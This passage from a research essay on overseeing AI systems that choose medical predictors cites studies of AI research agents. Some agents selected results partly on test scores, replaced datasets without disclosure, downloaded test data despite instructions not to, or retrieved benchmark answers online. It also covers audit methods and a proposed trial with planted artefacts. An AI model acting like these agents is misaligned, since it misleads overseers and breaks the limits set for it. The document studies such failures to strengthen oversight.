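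The best model's designs averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs and 52% for random ones. Removing the selection bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5% among models that experimented step by step, and from 65.4% to 72.6% among models that answered in one attempt. Other language models graded the written explanations and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. These graders agreed only moderately on causal reasoning, but the survival rates do not depend on their grades.

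More thinking time did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 reached 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest. In about 10% of the antenna sessions, the model found a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a stronger one.

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 life-science tasks. Some datasets had planted defects or confounders and others were clean, with identical instructions for both. The models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations about data quality, but in only 34.2% of those about whether an analysis was sound.

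The model did not always change its conclusion when it noticed a problem. It received full marks for recognising the problem in 425 evaluations of flawed analyses, but in 126 of these (30%) it received only half marks for how well its conclusions reflected the problem.

The models also raised many false alarms, accepting clean data in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of its eight clean datasets, and Claude Opus 5 accepted five. With only eight clean datasets per model, these individual rates are imprecise, but the overall rate is low enough to matter. If 20 of 100 predictors are unsound, a reviewer that flags 90% of the unsound ones and 70% of the sound ones raises 74 flags, and only 18 are correct.

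Two of the problems in Huang and colleagues' tasks, contaminated samples and mismatched genome versions, usually leave traces in the data. Uneven detection may leave none, so the models could be worse at recognising it than their performance on these tasks suggests.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a system used the data. *DSGym* (2026) reports that when researchers withheld the data files, agents' performance fell by only 40.5% on one set of data-analysis questions and 44.4% on another. An AI system could similarly recommend smoking and high blood pressure as predictors of stroke without learning anything from the hospital's records.

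Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for leakage and selective reporting in two older systems that carry out research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But both systems sometimes replaced the supplied dataset with a subset of it or an artificial one, and they did not always disclose this in the resulting papers.

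They also tested how each system chose which experiment to report. They gave each system five candidates, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the weakest training and validation results. Afterward, it chose that candidate in 49% of trials. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore selecting partly on test scores, which makes the reported accuracy too high.

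### Whether auditors find the problem

The reversal of test scores also shows how to audit a proxy objective. An overseer changes only the proxy and checks whether the system's choices change to match. This requires access to the selection process, which a finished paper does not provide.

Luo and colleagues tested how well an AI auditor could detect four problems, including data leakage and selective reporting, when given different materials. For each problem they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, in some cases because the researchers had inserted it. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it had the system's logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it flagged 30% of the sound projects.

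In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference with a newer auditor and better-organised logs. They took 50 claims from an AI system's project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. The auditor's F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of altered claims it found, was 0.965 with the full logs and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was of very little use.

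They also asked eight people to find errors planted in a paper, giving each person up to an hour.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full logs and an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The groups are very small, and the second group had both the logs and the auditor, so the study cannot separate their effects. A more important limit is that each altered claim contradicted something in the logs, so an auditor could find it by careful comparison. If a system honestly reports that colonoscopy predicts stroke codes, the claim is consistent with every log and every line of code, and even an excellent auditor of this kind could approve it.

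Other audits, such as those in Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), look for hidden objectives that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. With detection bias, everyone can see that the system predicts stroke codes, but the auditor has to realise that codes and strokes differ in a way that affects the recommendation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives. An auditor told only that the outcome is "stroke" may never ask how the hospital recorded it.

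A second AI system is less useful as a reviewer if it shares the first one's assumptions. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), a study of medical AI systems that work in groups, notes that AI judges inherit the blind spots of the systems they supervise. It concludes that the evidence for oversight has to come from outside the systems' transcript.

### What the overseer must have

An overseer needs at least five things.

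- The origin of each field. A column called "stroke" could contain emergency diagnoses, old diagnoses copied forward or insurance claims. The system may guess from the name, so the overseer needs the form, code list or staff member that can answer the five tracing questions.
- Logs of who had each test and when, including negative results. Two groups of 1,000 people might each have 40 recorded cases, although doctors tested 200 people in one group and 800 in the other. The diagnoses look identical, and only the logs reveal the difference. The overseer also needs these logs to build a collection-only model.
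- Every predictor and check that the system tried, including those it rejected. Otherwise the overseer cannot judge how many of the reported associations could be due to chance. The system could also report negative controls selectively. If 14 of 20 control outcomes indicate uneven detection and the system reports three of the other six, the predictor will appear sound.
- The ability to rerun the analysis and change it. The system's own code may faithfully reproduce a mistake, so the overseer must be able to substitute another outcome, hold out a hospital or add a control. Rerunning the work on the original data would also reveal undisclosed subsets like those that Luo and colleagues found. An overseer who is not allowed to hold patient records can send code for the hospital to run.
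- Independent outcomes from a random sample, which the system has never seen. These are the only item on the list that can directly show whether a predictor works for the target.

The independent outcomes lose their value if the system can use them to choose its predictors. Suppose 20 models all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the sample estimates each AUROC with a standard error of 0.02. If the estimation errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.74 by luck. The overseer should therefore keep the outcomes on a separate computer, fix the list of predictors in advance and use the sample once.

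Telling an AI system not to access test data is not enough to prevent it. Queen and colleagues found that their own system had downloaded test data during a protein project despite instructions not to. They returned to an earlier saved version, blocked the relevant web addresses and repeated the later work. They also excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet.

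Labels that a language model assigns from medical notes are not an independent measure of the outcome. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that different language models make different labelling errors, so the estimated effect of a predictor can depend on which model labelled the outcome. Even a model that read the notes perfectly would miss a stroke that no doctor knew about, because there would be no notes on it.

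### Limiting what the system can use

An overseer who cannot check everything can instead limit the system's inputs. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse this choice mathematically in *Friend or Foe*. In their main example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and fails in the other 60%. Treating a patient scores +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. With no further information, the best choice is to treat nobody, for an average score of 0.

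The doctors now give an AI system a characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this, the average rises to 0.40. A system with the wrong objective could report that two-thirds of the larger group needs treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known overall figure of 40%, so the doctors would not notice the error. They would treat the larger group, in which nobody benefits, for an average of −0.60.

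Giving the system less information reduces both the possible harm and the possible benefit. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system receives only a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. The largest possible gain also falls, from 0.25 to 0.01.

In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also let the overseer fix the share of people treated in each group. They count training on a measurable proxy as a possible source of misalignment, so the analysis covers models trained on records. In their model, a cautious overseer relies on AI only for groups in which treatment is about as likely to help as not, because better information is most valuable there.

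Suppose a programme can screen 1,000 people who have no diagnosis. Group A has 40 undiagnosed cases and group B has 120, but a model trained on the records would rank everyone in A above everyone in B. Giving each group a fixed share of the screening places would help.

| People screened | New cases expected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from A | About 4 |
| 500 from each group | About 8 |
| 1,000 from B | About 12 |

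An equal split doubles the number of new cases without requiring the detection probabilities, but it does not correct for other predictors of detection within each group.

These results describe possible gains and losses, not how much accuracy a real model would lose. The worst case also assumes that the system works against the overseer and that the unknown facts are unfavorable, which is too pessimistic for a model that merely learned from biased records.

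The overseer needs an independent sample to measure how much removing a predictor really reduces accuracy. In the two-group example, removing group membership lowers the AUROC against the records but not against the true cases.

Restricting inputs also makes it harder for the system to check its own work. Withholding visit counts prevents the system from using them as predictors, but also from testing whether a colonoscopy code simply identifies people with many visits. The overseer can keep the visit data and run that check separately.

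### A trial with planted artefacts

Researchers could measure how often reviewers catch detection bias by planting it in simulated data with known true outcomes. Each reviewer would receive a set of dossiers, each containing a dataset, one recommended predictor and an AI system's justification for it. For each dossier, the reviewer would decide whether the predictor is associated with the target itself or only with the recorded outcome.

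The dossiers should come in matched pairs. Each dataset has 10,000 people with the predictor and 10,000 without it.

| | True risk with and without predictor | Detection with and without predictor | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound predictor | 2% and 1% | 80% and 80% | 160 and 80 |
| Planted artefact | 2% and 2% | 80% and 40% | 160 and 80 |

The recorded cases are identical in both versions, so the difference has to appear in other data. In the artefact version, the testing logs would record more frequent testing of people with the predictor, and a well-matched negative control would have a ratio of about 2. Other pairs could use the suspicion and source routes, or a real predictor whose effect looks larger than it is because of how cases are detected.

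The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of three conditions:

1. The justification and the recorded associations only.
2. The same, plus the origin of each field, the testing logs, the system's rejected attempts and the ability to rerun the analysis.
3. Everything in condition 2, plus an AI assistant from a different developer.

Nobody in condition 1 should do better than chance. If they do, the wording of the dossiers reveals the answer. Comparing conditions 1 and 2 measures the value of access, and comparing conditions 2 and 3 measures the value of the assistant.

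Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 90 reviews of planted artefacts per condition, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for outcome samples. Reviews by the same person tend to be similar, so 120 would be safer. If each person reviews four artefacts and four sound predictors, the trial needs 30 people per condition, or 90 across the three conditions. At an hour per dossier, it would take 720 hours of reviewers' time, which a research funder or a regulator could afford.

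AI reviewers could judge the same dossiers under conditions 1 and 2. Running one model 100 times on one dossier would mostly produce the same judgment, so the researchers should use many dossiers and several models.

Earlier experiments suggest that half the dossiers should use invented names for diseases and predictors, so that reviewers cannot rely on what they have read about colonoscopy. They also suggest that file names should reveal nothing. In Chen and colleagues' drone experiment, some models discovered the scenario's hidden name, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in those trials until the researchers removed the name.

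Scoring has to count the sound predictors a reviewer wrongly rejects as well as the artefacts they catch, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every artefact but is useless. When artefacts and sound predictors are equally common, a reviewer who catches 90% of artefacts but rejects 70% of sound predictors is right 60% of the time, while one who catches 65% of artefacts and rejects 15% of sound predictors is right 75% of the time. Reviewers should also identify how data collection produced the association and estimate the true risk ratio, because someone can reject a bad predictor for the wrong reason.

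The same simulations can test the system that proposes predictors. The researchers would give it two datasets with the same true risks but opposite detection patterns. If its recommendations reverse when the detection patterns do, it is choosing predictors of recorded diagnoses rather than of the disease. They could repeat the test after telling it that the target is the disease itself, and after giving it the testing logs, to see whether it uses either piece of information.

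Simulated data contain only the artefacts that someone thought of, and may be tidier than hospital records, so a second stage could use real data. For example, the researchers could delete half of the diagnoses among people without a certain code, which would create an artefact of known size. Real records would already contain unknown detection bias, so a reviewer who rejects a predictor to which the researchers added no artefact might be right. To score those cases fairly, they would need an independent outcome sample for at least some of the real predictors.
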